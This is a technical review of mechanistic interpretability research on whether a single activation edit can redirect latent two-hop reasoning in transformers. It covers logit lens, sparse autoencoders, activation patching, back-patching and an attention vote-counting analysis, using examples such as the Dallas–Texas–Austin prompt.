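# Can editing one position redirect multi-hop reasoning in a transformer?

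## What are multi-hop reasoning, internal features and single-position edits?

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by chaining facts, using the result of one lookup as the input to the next. Language models often do this without writing down the intermediate step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this prompt to test whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step, since the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If it does, some pattern of numbers inside the model temporarily represents Texas. Researchers can often find such a pattern and tell at which word, and how deep in the network, it occurs.

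If they overwrite it at that one word with the pattern for California, the model sometimes answers "Sacramento" and sometimes still answers "Austin". Explaining the difference takes some vocabulary, mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how.

### The grid of layers and positions

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The computation can be drawn as a grid, with tokens running from left to right, layers from bottom to top, and one vector in each cell. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents an interactive viewer based on this grid. Its test model, Google's open Gemma-3-4B-it, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

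Each column of the grid is a token position. A name can span several positions, so an edit "at the entity" can mean an edit at more than one. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (*PatchLens*, 2026). "Dallas" is an easier case because it takes up only one position.

Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it.

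Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at position $t$ it gives a weight to every position it can see, takes a weighted sum of material from those positions, and adds the sum to the vector at $t$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of neurons) then works on the vector at $t$ alone. Normalization steps aside, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}), \qquad h_{\ell,t} = \tilde h_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\tilde h_{\ell,t})$$

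The list inside $\mathrm{Attn}$ stops at $t$. This restriction, called causal masking, means that a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In the Dallas prompt, the columns for "capital", "state" and "containing" are therefore identical whether the next word is "Dallas" or "Oakland", so they can't represent a state inferred from the city. Only the "Dallas" and "is" columns can represent Texas. The last column alone has access to the entire prompt, and the model takes its next word from the top of that column. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place for any computation that needs the full input.

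By the same rule, changing the vector at "Dallas" after layer 21 can affect only the cells above it in its own column and the cells in higher rows to the right. The edit doesn't remove any information that had already moved from "Dallas" to the column for "is" in the lower layers.

### Two hops, with the middle written or unwritten

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, write a two-hop question as a chain of entities and relations:

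$$e_1 \xrightarrow{\;r_1\;} e_2 \xrightarrow{\;r_2\;} e_3$$

Here $e_1$ is Dallas, $r_1$ is "lies in the state of", $e_2$ is Texas, $r_2$ is "has as its capital" and $e_3$ is Austin. Texas is the intermediate entity, which many papers call the bridge entity. English often states the hops in reverse order, as this prompt does, so the model processes "capital" before it has a state to apply it to. Longer chains have the same structure. For example, the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has the intermediate values 21 and 42 and the answer 49.

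A model can answer correctly without reasoning in two hops, because it may have memorized the ending of a nearly identical sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both a real two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. Overwriting the model's representation of Texas therefore interferes with the two-step route but may leave the shortcut intact.

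Reasoning is latent when the model never writes out the intermediate entity as a token. In chain of thought, by contrast, the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it gives the capital. "Texas" then has its own position in the text, where every later position can attend to it and a person can change it by retyping the word. When the reasoning is latent, the model represents Texas in the activations at the position of "Dallas" or "is", mixed with other information.

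The two-hop test in *AlignSAE* is not latent by this definition, because the model writes out the intermediate entity. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to output "$e_2$; $e_3$", so that for a question like "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" it names the mentor and then the classmate. They edit the relation, which is the only part that stays unwritten. The equivalent edit on the Dallas prompt would be to leave Texas alone and replace "capital of" with "largest city of", which should give Houston.

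### Reading a vector

The plainest reading tool is a linear probe, a classifier that someone trains on vectors with known labels. It learns a direction $w_k$ for each concept $k$ and scores a new vector $h$ by how far it points that way:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

For Texas, one would collect vectors from many prompts that imply Texas and many that imply other states, then fit the classifier to tell them apart. Anthropic's global-workspace paper uses a version that needs no training. It takes the average vector over prompts that imply one intermediate through different cues, and subtracts the average over all the intermediates.

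The logit lens needs no labels. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the step that normally comes at the very top, where a matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. This works well near the top and worse lower down, because lower layers may not store information in the coordinates that $W_U$ decodes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by replacing $h$ with $J_\ell h$. The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ shifts the top-layer vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts in Anthropic's version. With this lens, Zahedi and colleagues found "Texas" among the high-ranking words in the "Dallas" column from layer 6 upward.

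A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the vector apart. It is a small separate network that rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The SAE is trained to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at or near zero. Each entry $z_j$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction in the model's own space. GPT-2's vectors have only 768 numbers, but Yang and colleagues gave their SAEs 10,000 free features for one task and 100,000 for another. In an ordinary SAE, researchers label features after training by looking at the texts that activate them. Often no single feature matches the concept they care about, because the SAE has spread it over many. *AlignSAE* is an attempt to fix this by reserving one feature, called a slot, for each concept on a list and training it with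 labels.

All of these tools show that something is decodable, but not whether the model uses it. *PatchLens* distinguishes observational techniques, which read the internal state without changing it, from interventional ones, which change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a lens may clearly decode a word that plays no part in the computation and may fail to detect one that does.

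### Changing a vector

Four edits cover most of the experiments. In the formulas, $v$ is a direction for some concept, $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and $h'$ is the vector after the edit.

| Edit | Formula | On the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction (steering) | $h' = h + \alpha v$ | Add some "California" |
| Ablate a direction | $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$ | Take out the "Texas" |
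| Replace the activation (activation patching) | $h' = h_{\text{other}}$ | Paste in the vector from the same prompt with "Oakland" for "Dallas" |
| Swap two coordinates | $h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$, with $c = V^{+}h$ | Exchange the amounts of "Texas" and "California" |

The direction can come from any of the reading tools: a probe's $w_k$, a lens direction for a word, or a column of an SAE's $W_d$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Experimenters usually try a range of values, because too small an $\alpha$ changes nothing and too large an $\alpha$ disrupts the computation. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000.

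The swap uses a matrix $V$ with two columns, the direction for Texas and the direction for California. Its pseudoinverse, $V^{+}$, computes how much of each direction the vector contains. If the vector contains 5 of Texas and 1 of California, the operation $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers, so the edited vector has 1 of Texas and 5 of California. The part of the vector at right angles to both directions stays the same. Zahedi and colleagues use a slightly different method, which removes the old word's component and adds a multiple of its size along the new word's direction, regardless of how much of the new word was already there.

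Replacement is a much blunter edit than a swap because it copies in everything the model had computed at that position in the other prompt. This makes it a useful upper bound on what any edit to that cell could achieve, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. Pasting Oakland's vector over Dallas's changes $e_1$ as well as $e_2$, whereas swapping Texas for California leaves Dallas in place. If the answer becomes "Sacramento" after a replacement, the layers above may have recomputed California from Oakland.

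A single-position edit changes one cell, meaning one token at one layer. An all-position edit makes the same change at every token position in some range, often across several layers. Zahedi and colleagues make their swaps in one cell, while the global-workspace paper makes its two-hop swaps at all token positions. Researchers describe both kinds of experiment as "swapping the intermediate", so their success rates can't be compared without knowing which positions were edited.

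### Two meanings of "binding"

The literature uses "binding" for two different things. In *AlignSAE* it means a reliable one-to-one match between a concept and an SAE slot. Yang and colleagues measure it with diagonal accuracy, which is how often each relation's own slot is the most active one, averaged over relations. Diagonal accuracy is 1 for a perfect match and about $1/R$ for guessing among $R$ relations. Slot binding describes how well the SAE sorts the model's vectors. Measuring it involves no edits, so the score can be high even if the model doesn't use the direction that the slot stands for.

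The other meaning concerns the model itself. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages that put Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, and then asked for Bob's city. To answer "Bangkok" the model has to keep track of who goes with which country, and it can only get that from the text. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it attaches a tag, a binding ID, to each item by adding a vector:

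$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

Here $f(a)$ represents the item, such as Thailand, and $b(k)$ is a tag that marks it as belonging to pair $k$. The name and country in a pair share the same $k$. The test swapped the tags on the two countries and changed nothing else. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairing fell from 0.99 and 1.00 for the two names to 0.00 and 0.03, while using random vectors in place of the tags left it at 0.98 or higher. Swapping the tags on the names as well brought it back to 0.97 and 0.99. This is good evidence that the model uses the tags, though the edit is broad, since it changes two items at once and covers all layers.

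The Dallas prompt does not require in-context binding, because the model's weights already store the fact that Dallas is in Texas. A prompt would require it if it said that Alice is in Dallas and Bob is in Oakland, then asked for the capital of Bob's state.

### No effect, disruption, redirection

Editing Texas into California can have three outcomes. The edit has no effect if the answer stays "Austin", which is how Zahedi and colleagues' swaps failed on simple fact lookup. It causes disruption if the answer changes to something the edit does not imply. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas, their model named other state capitals. *AlignSAE* reports a milder case, in which steering a question about someone's university toward their major produced "Geography", a major but the wrong one, since the person had studied physical therapy. The edit causes redirection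 if the output becomes the specific answer that the edited content implies. In Zahedi and colleagues' opening example, a swap in the "Dallas" column at layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin", at 92% probability, to "Sacramento", at 89%.

Disrupting an answer is weak evidence because almost any large enough disturbance can do it, so a broken answer shows at most that the cell mattered somehow. Redirecting the model to a specific target answer is much harder to do by accident. In a control test on fact lookup, random edits of the same size as Zahedi and colleagues' swaps produced the target answer for at most 1% of pairs.

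Adding the direction for "Sacramento" itself in the last column can also make the model answer "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues did the equivalent on country–capital questions, and from layer 7 upward the word whose direction they added became the top prediction at least 90% of the time. This kind of edit writes the answer in directly, so it tests nothing about California or the second hop. To support a claim about reasoning, the edit has to change the intermediate step (Texas, or the relation "capital of") and leave the model to work out the rest.

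The usual score is swap success, the share of trials in which the edit yields the target answer. This score misses partial effects. An edit that lowered the probability of "Austin" from 92% to 60% and raised that of "Sacramento" by the same amount would count as a failure. But this strictness alone can hardly explain the gap in *AlignSAE*, where slot binding in the two-hop task was perfect and swap success stayed below 8%.

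## Where does a transformer hold the intermediate entity?

A single-position edit can fail because it changes an activation that doesn't contain the intermediate entity, $e_2$, or one that the rest of the model has already used. Experimenters therefore need to know where $e_2$ is and when the model uses it before concluding that a feature has no control over the answer.

Because of causal masking, word order determines where $e_2$ can first appear. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the relations come first, so the model can compute $e_2$ (John Lennon) at "Imagine". In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the earliest possible position is "mother". The last position can hold $e_2$ in both prompts. Most of the disagreement is about which layers hold it.

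### The 2024 picture

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in pretrained LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 prompts that covered 52 combinations of relations. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of a phrase that describes the intermediate entity $e_2$, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'", and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then substituted a song by someone else and counted how often "Superstition" gave the higher log probability. At the best layer, it did so in 71% of cases in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

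The 71% is the lens's clearest reading of $e_2$, and it comes from layer 31, the top layer of the 7B model. At that layer, a vector in an earlier column can't affect the answer, because no layer remains above it to carry its information to the final column.

For the second hop they used an edit. They pushed the same vector in the direction that raises the lens score for Stevie Wonder fastest:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\nabla_h \log p_{\text{lens}}(e_2 \mid h)$$

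They then tested whether the model's completion of the two-hop prompt moved closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of prompts at the best layer of the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, so the model ten times larger did no better. Both hops passed together for about 40% of prompts, against 25% by chance. Some relations did much better. On questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, the second hop passed more than 80% of the time at every model size. But the test takes the derivative at $\alpha = 0$, so it shows only the direction in which a tiny push moves the output, and a full-sized edit could still leave the answer unchanged.

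*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) looked for both entities in six pretrained models, from Pythia 6.9B to LLaMA 3 70B. It used Patchscopes, which can find entities in lower layers where the logit lens misses them. Patchscopes pastes a vector into the same model while the model processes an unrelated prompt, a list of entities with short descriptions that ends in the placeholder "x". If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector encoded John Lennon. The test is lenient because one success was enough, and Biran and colleagues tried every layer as the place to paste and sampled three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, that allowed nearly a hundred attempts per vector.

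On questions that the models answered correctly, $e_2$ appeared at the last token of $e_1$ in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. It first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average in LLaMA 2 7B, and at layer 27.1 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. The answer, $e_3$, appeared at the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86% of cases, first at layer 16.2 on average in LLaMA 2 7B and layer 30.7 in LLaMA 3 70B. This suggests that the lower layers find $e_2$ at an early position, attention then carries it to the end, and the upper layers look up $e_3$.

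To check the middle step, they blocked the last position from attending to the last token of $e_1$ over seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Combining this with two reading tests, they detected information moving between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered cases. Blocking attention alone can't show whether the missing information was about John Lennon or only about "Imagine". *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) searches more specifically for the attention heads that carry this information. A head qualifies if it matters when the model must infer $e_2$ but not when the prompt supplies it. For a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, copying one such head's output into a separate prompt made the model write "Australia".

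At about the same time, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied a small transformer trained on synthetic facts until it grokked, meaning it began to answer new questions correctly long after it had memorized the training ones. Biran and colleagues describe this model's two-hop circuit as similar to the pathway in their pretrained models.

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, complicated the idea that there is one intermediate entity to find. They gave four pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. In the middle layers, the logit lens showed several candidate countries at once. They fitted a linear map from the country scores $a_2$ to the scores of all the possible final answers, $a_3$:

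$$a_3 \approx Q\,a_2$$

The matrix $Q$ depends on the second-hop question, not on the celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained on average more than half of the variance in the final scores. For calling codes at layer 25 of LLaMA 2 13B, they explained 86%. When Shalev and colleagues fitted $Q$ on real celebrities and applied it to invented names, it still explained over 30% of the variance.

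If the model runs the second hop on the whole list of candidates, swapping Texas for California leaves Oklahoma and the others in place, and each still makes its own capital more likely. That probably matters little when one candidate dominates. But Shalev and colleagues made no edits, so the correlation might arise because the celebrity's name activates both the country and the calling code independently. They argue that this is less likely because the runners-up appear in matching order.

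### Giving the second hop another pass

Biran and colleagues focused on questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both single hops correctly. They suggest that the facts needed for the second hop may sit in layers that the computation has already passed by the time $e_2$ reaches the last position. The timing of $e_2$ alone supports this only weakly, because in the failed cases it appeared later at the $e_1$ position in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two.

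Back-patching is a better test. It takes the vector at position $t$ from a higher layer $\ell_s$ and puts it back at the same position in a lower layer $\ell_t$ of the same prompt:

$$h'_{\ell_t,\,t} = h_{\ell_s,\,t}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

The layers above $\ell_t$ then process it again. Unlike the Texas swap, this edit adds no outside information, so if it corrects an answer, the model had already computed something useful, but in too late a layer to complete the reasoning. Back-patching at the last token of $e_1$ corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, and back-patching at the last token of the prompt corrected 36% to 62%.

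These rates are upper bounds, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Choosing the layers in advance would repair fewer questions, and with so many attempts, some repairs may be luck. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a different fault in the same family of models. They used the other word order ("Mozart's mother's spouse is"), so the model processes $e_1$ and $r_1$ before it reaches $r_2$. On 568 questions about people, they compared how the pretrained LLaMA 2 7B ranked three candidate answers. The correct $e_3$ ranked highest in 52.3% of cases. When the model failed, it usually favored the intermediate entity (Mozart's mother), which ranked highest in 42.4% of cases, over the answer to the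 wrong single hop (Mozart's own spouse), which ranked highest in 5.3%.

To find out why, they traced which neurons raise the output's score and which lower neurons feed those, a method they call logit flow. A neuron's score is the gain in log probability of the output $s$ when its contribution $v$ joins the vector $h$:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

The failures drew more on the position of "mother" than the successes did. The vector there can't reflect the word "spouse" that follows, so in its upper layers it promotes "Maria" as the output. When the last position reads that vector around layer 28, it picks up a strong push toward "Maria", and only layers 28 to 31 are left to look up her husband. This partly supports the account in *Hopping Too Late*, but here the second hop does happen, and the push toward "Maria" outweighs its result. Replacing Maria with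 another woman in the upper layers at "mother" would presumably make the model name that woman instead of her husband, so the edit wouldn't redirect the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues' repair is a trained attention step that reaches downward. Ordinary attention takes its queries, keys and values from one layer. Back attention takes the queries from a low layer $h_s$ and the keys and values from higher layers $h_t$ of a completed pass, adds the result at the low layer and runs the model again:

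$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

In a one-layer toy transformer that learned two-digit addition from scratch, the module raised accuracy from 83.8% to 93.8%, slightly above a two-layer transformer's 92.5%. In pretrained models, Yu and colleagues added it at layer 6 and trained only the new part. Accuracy on questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. The module was trained on the task and the baseline models were not, so some of the gain could come from practice with the question format. The attention weights are better evidence about location, though they come from one example. On the Mozart prompt, the module brought information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 of the last position, which is roughly what someone would do by hand after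 reading the logit-flow results.

### A toy model where the place is known

Nobody can be sure which answers a pretrained model has memorized. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on invented facts, following the data design of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. The dataset has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and each entity has 20 randomly assigned facts, for 40,000 in total. A two-hop question consists of three tokens, an entity $e_1$ and two relations $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the model has to output the entity $e_3$. The model learned all 40,000 single facts, but its 273,600 two-hop training questions used only 95% of them.

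The model quickly memorized the training questions. Much later, it began to answer new questions that combined facts used in the two-hop training questions, and eventually got them all right. Later still, it reached over 80% accuracy on questions whose first fact had appeared in training only on its own. On questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy was still near chance after 3.5 million steps.

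Zhang and colleagues then located $e_2$, first by reading. The logit lens showed a high probability for $e_2$ at the $r_1$ position by layer 5. At the $r_2$ position, the probability of $e_3$ began to rise in layer 6. They followed this with three interventions:

- Adding noise to the layer-5 vector at $r_1$ sharply reduced the number of correct answers.
- Blocking attention from $r_2$ to $r_1$ in layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy nearly to zero. Blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect.
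- They replaced the layer-5 vector at $r_1$ with one from a different single fact that ends in the same $e_2$. They also replaced the material at the $r_2$ position with that from a question with a different answer, so a correct answer had to come through the pasted vector. The success rate rose during training together with accuracy on new questions.

This is the most complete evidence in the literature covered here that a transformer holds the intermediate entity in one location. One cell holds $e_2$, and the upper layers read it from there and can also use an equivalent vector from another context. However, the setting is about as favourable as one could design, because the facts are random, so $e_1$ gives no statistical hint of $e_3$, and the prompt has no extra words where a second copy could be stored.

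The same experiments explain the failures. When the model learns the single fact $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$, its lower layers find $e_3$ at the $r_2$ position, and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. A nearly linear map from layer 5 to the top reproduces this second step. This training doesn't teach the upper layers to look up $r_2$ from an internal vector for $e_2$. They learn such lookups only from two-hop questions, one fact at a time, so the model can't use a fact as the second hop if it has only seen that fact alone.

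If multi-hop reasoning fails because the upper layers can't repeat the lower layers' lookups, letting them reuse those lookups should help. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the second half of the network repeats the first. Accuracy rose to as much as 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and 84% when both were. The similarity between the layer-5 vector for $e_2$ and the same entity's layer-1 vector rose from about zero to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. A GPT-2-style model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases. Back-patching and back attention work similarly, by sending a high-layer vector through lower layers. Results from pretrained and toy models agree on this point, which makes the evidence for the depth problem fairly convincing.

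Even at the right kind of position, an edit can fail if it comes too late. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models of a different design, which process a series of extra positions containing vectors instead of words before they answer. Replacing the activations at the marker that opens the series with those from a prompt with a different $e_2$ produced the other prompt's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 71.5% at the second extra position and 0.5% by the fifth.

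### Answers that appear before the intermediate entity

If the model must find $e_2$ before $e_3$, $e_2$ should become readable at an earlier layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with Patchscopes on the pretrained models GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four hops. They compared the earliest layer at which the first intermediate entity appears at the subject's last token with the earliest layer at which the final answer appears at the end of the prompt. Under the hop-by-hop account, the answer should first appear at a later layer than the entity.

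In Llama 3 8B, the answer to four-hop questions became readable before an intermediate entity on average, at layer 4.2 against 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They report no inversion for two-hop questions, where the averages keep the expected order (layer 4.6 for the intermediate entity $e_2$ and 10.1 for the answer $e_3$). But inversion is a common exception among individual two-hop questions, the kind this report covers. Among correctly answered questions where both entities were readable, the answer came strictly first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

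The earliest layer is a fragile statistic because the test has so many chances to succeed, and one lucky hit low in the network sets the value. Liu and colleagues note that outputs from low layers tend to mention common entities such as countries, whatever the vector contains. When they filtered out the outputs least similar to the question, the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 survived, though only barely under one filter (5.8 against 5.9). In GPT-J, the four-hop averages don't invert.

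The older data provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. In Biran and colleagues' results for correct answers, $e_3$ first appears at the last position at a lower average layer than $e_2$ does in three of the six models. These models may well have used $e_2$ at the earlier position, but the answer can evidently form at the last position without a readable copy of $e_2$ appearing there first.

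Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model has more than one way to the answer. Written for two hops, their proposal is:

$$P(e_3 \mid x) \approx P(\text{hop} \mid x)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct} \mid x)\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct}, x) + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. The hop-by-hop path goes through $e_2$. On the direct path, the words of the prompt together produce $e_3$ without $e_2$, much as "Imagine" and "spouse" might suggest Yoko Ono to someone who never thinks of the song's performer. The remaining terms cover any other routes. Editing $e_2$ does not change the direct term, which is like the shortcut in the Dallas example. How the two paths compete inside attention is a separate problem.

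The formula organizes the results, but Liu and colleagues don't estimate its weights. One of their interventions provides some evidence about those weights. They ran each question normally but replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run with noise added to the subject, then measured the drop in the correct answer's probability. In GPT-J, corrupting the lower layers at the end of the prompt did more damage than corrupting the subject's position, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The same corruption did much less damage in the stronger Llama 3 8B. Direct recall may therefore matter most in weak models and on hard questions, although two models provide little evidence of a trend.

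### Agreement on position, conflict on depth

Every study that looks for $e_2$ before the end of the prompt finds it at or just after the position where the model has seen both $e_1$ and $r_1$. The layer results appear much less consistent across studies.

| Study | Model | Reading tool | Position | Layer for $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B (pretrained) | Logit lens | End of the phrase describing $e_2$ | Clearest at the top layer |
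| Biran and colleagues | LLaMA 3 8B (pretrained) | Patchscopes | Last token of $e_1$ | First at 8.9 of 32 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B (pretrained) | Patchscopes | Last token of $e_1$ | First at 4.6 of 32 |
| Yu and colleagues | LLaMA 2 7B (pretrained) | Logit flow | $r_1$ | 20 to 31 of 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8-layer GPT-2 style (toy) | Logit lens | $r_1$ | Strong by 5 of 8 |

Much of the spread in reported layers comes from differences between the tools. The logit lens and logit flow detect $e_2$ once the vector is close to producing it as an output word, which happens in late layers. Patchscopes can detect it in much earlier layers. The choice of questions also matters, since the same tool on the same model gives layer 8.9 with one set and 4.6 with another. A layer number from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to where an edit should go. An edit has to come after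 the model has formed $e_2$ and before the last position has copied it, and only an intervention can show which layers those are.

### How often the model may skip the intermediate entity

Several results suggest that a model may answer correctly without going through $e_2$. Biran and colleagues removed every query that a model could still answer with $e_1$ or $r_1$ deleted, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 queries, depending on the model. The share of correct answers removed is probably higher, because models get most of these queries wrong. The five models that Yu and colleagues tested on questions from the same dataset answered between 4% and 12% correctly before the repair. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after an edit had removed the first fact.

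*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested models on questions designed to exclude shortcuts. The latent success rate was 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o, both strong models at the time. The rate depended heavily on the type of intermediate entity, $e_2$. When $e_2$ was a country, the two models reached 82.6% and 84.5%, but when it was a year, they reached only 6.7% and 5.7%. Editing experiments that use countries or American states therefore use unusually favourable cases. A swap that changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is weak evidence about questions where $e_2$ is a year.

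None of these figures measures how often a model skips $e_2$. In Biran and colleagues' results, Patchscopes found no $e_2$ in a quarter to a half of correct answers, but it may have missed an $e_2$ that was there. When $e_3$ appears early, some support for the answer has formed without a readable $e_2$, but the final answer may still depend on $e_2$ as well. Only the toy model gives an unambiguous result, and that result changes during training. Early on, while the model is still memorizing, $e_3$ becomes probable at the $r_2$ position before $e_2$ is clear at $r_1$. After training, nearly every correct two-hop answer depends on the upper layers reading from the $r_1$ position.

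## How can attention preserve the original answer after one position is edited?

In *AlignSAE*, Yang and colleagues suggest that their two-hop swaps failed because they edited only one position in one layer, while the model's computation of $e_3$ depends on attention to all the earlier positions. They leave edits at several positions to future work, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Its plausibility depends on how much of the model an edit can affect and how much support for the original answer lies elsewhere.

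### What an edit can reach

Because of causal masking, a change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ can spread only upward and to the right:

$$h_{\ell,t}\ \text{can affect}\ h_{\ell',t'}\ \text{only if}\ \ell' > \ell\ \text{and}\ t' \ge t$$

Every column to the left of the edit therefore stays the same at every layer, and attention in every layer above the edit can read those columns again. For example, suppose an edit at "is", the last word of the Dallas prompt, replaces Texas with California after layer 15. The "Dallas" column still represents Texas. If a head in layer 16 copies the state from "Dallas" to "is", it adds Texas back alongside California, and heads in later layers can do the same.

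Editing the "Dallas" column has the opposite problem, since any copy of Texas that had already reached "is" stays there. The change also has to pass through at least one attention head to affect the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that only a component at the output position can affect the output directly.

### Counting votes

In symbols, the weighted sum that an attention head takes at one position is:

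$$o = \sum_{j} a_j\,u_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

An attention head's output is $\sum_j a_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is the vector position $j$ supplies and $a_j$ is the weight the head gives it. If the weights stay fixed, editing a set of positions $S$ changes only their terms, so the output changes by $\sum_{j\in S} a_j(u'_j - u_j)$. For a position with a fifth of the weight, only a fifth of the change in its vector reaches the output.

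To see when that flips the answer, reduce each position's material to one number, its support for "Austin" over "Sacramento". Let every unedited position vote +1 and every edited position vote $-s$, and let $a_S$ be the total weight on the edited positions. The votes add up to

$$(1 - a_S) - s\,a_S$$

and the answer flips when this falls below zero, which requires $s > (1-a_S)/a_S$. With five positions of equal weight, the thresholds are:

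| Positions edited | Weight $a_S$ | $s$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

An $s$ of 1 is a perfect swap, meaning the edited position supports "Sacramento" as strongly as it used to support "Austin". At that strength, the edited positions need more than half the weight, so three of the five must be edited. A single edit would have to be four times as strong as a perfect swap.

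Real attention heads don't weight all positions equally. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention on average. One position with 60% of the weight is as good a target for an edit as three with 20% each. The hypothesis in *AlignSAE* therefore requires the other positions to supply a large share of the support for the original answer, not just to be accessible to attention.

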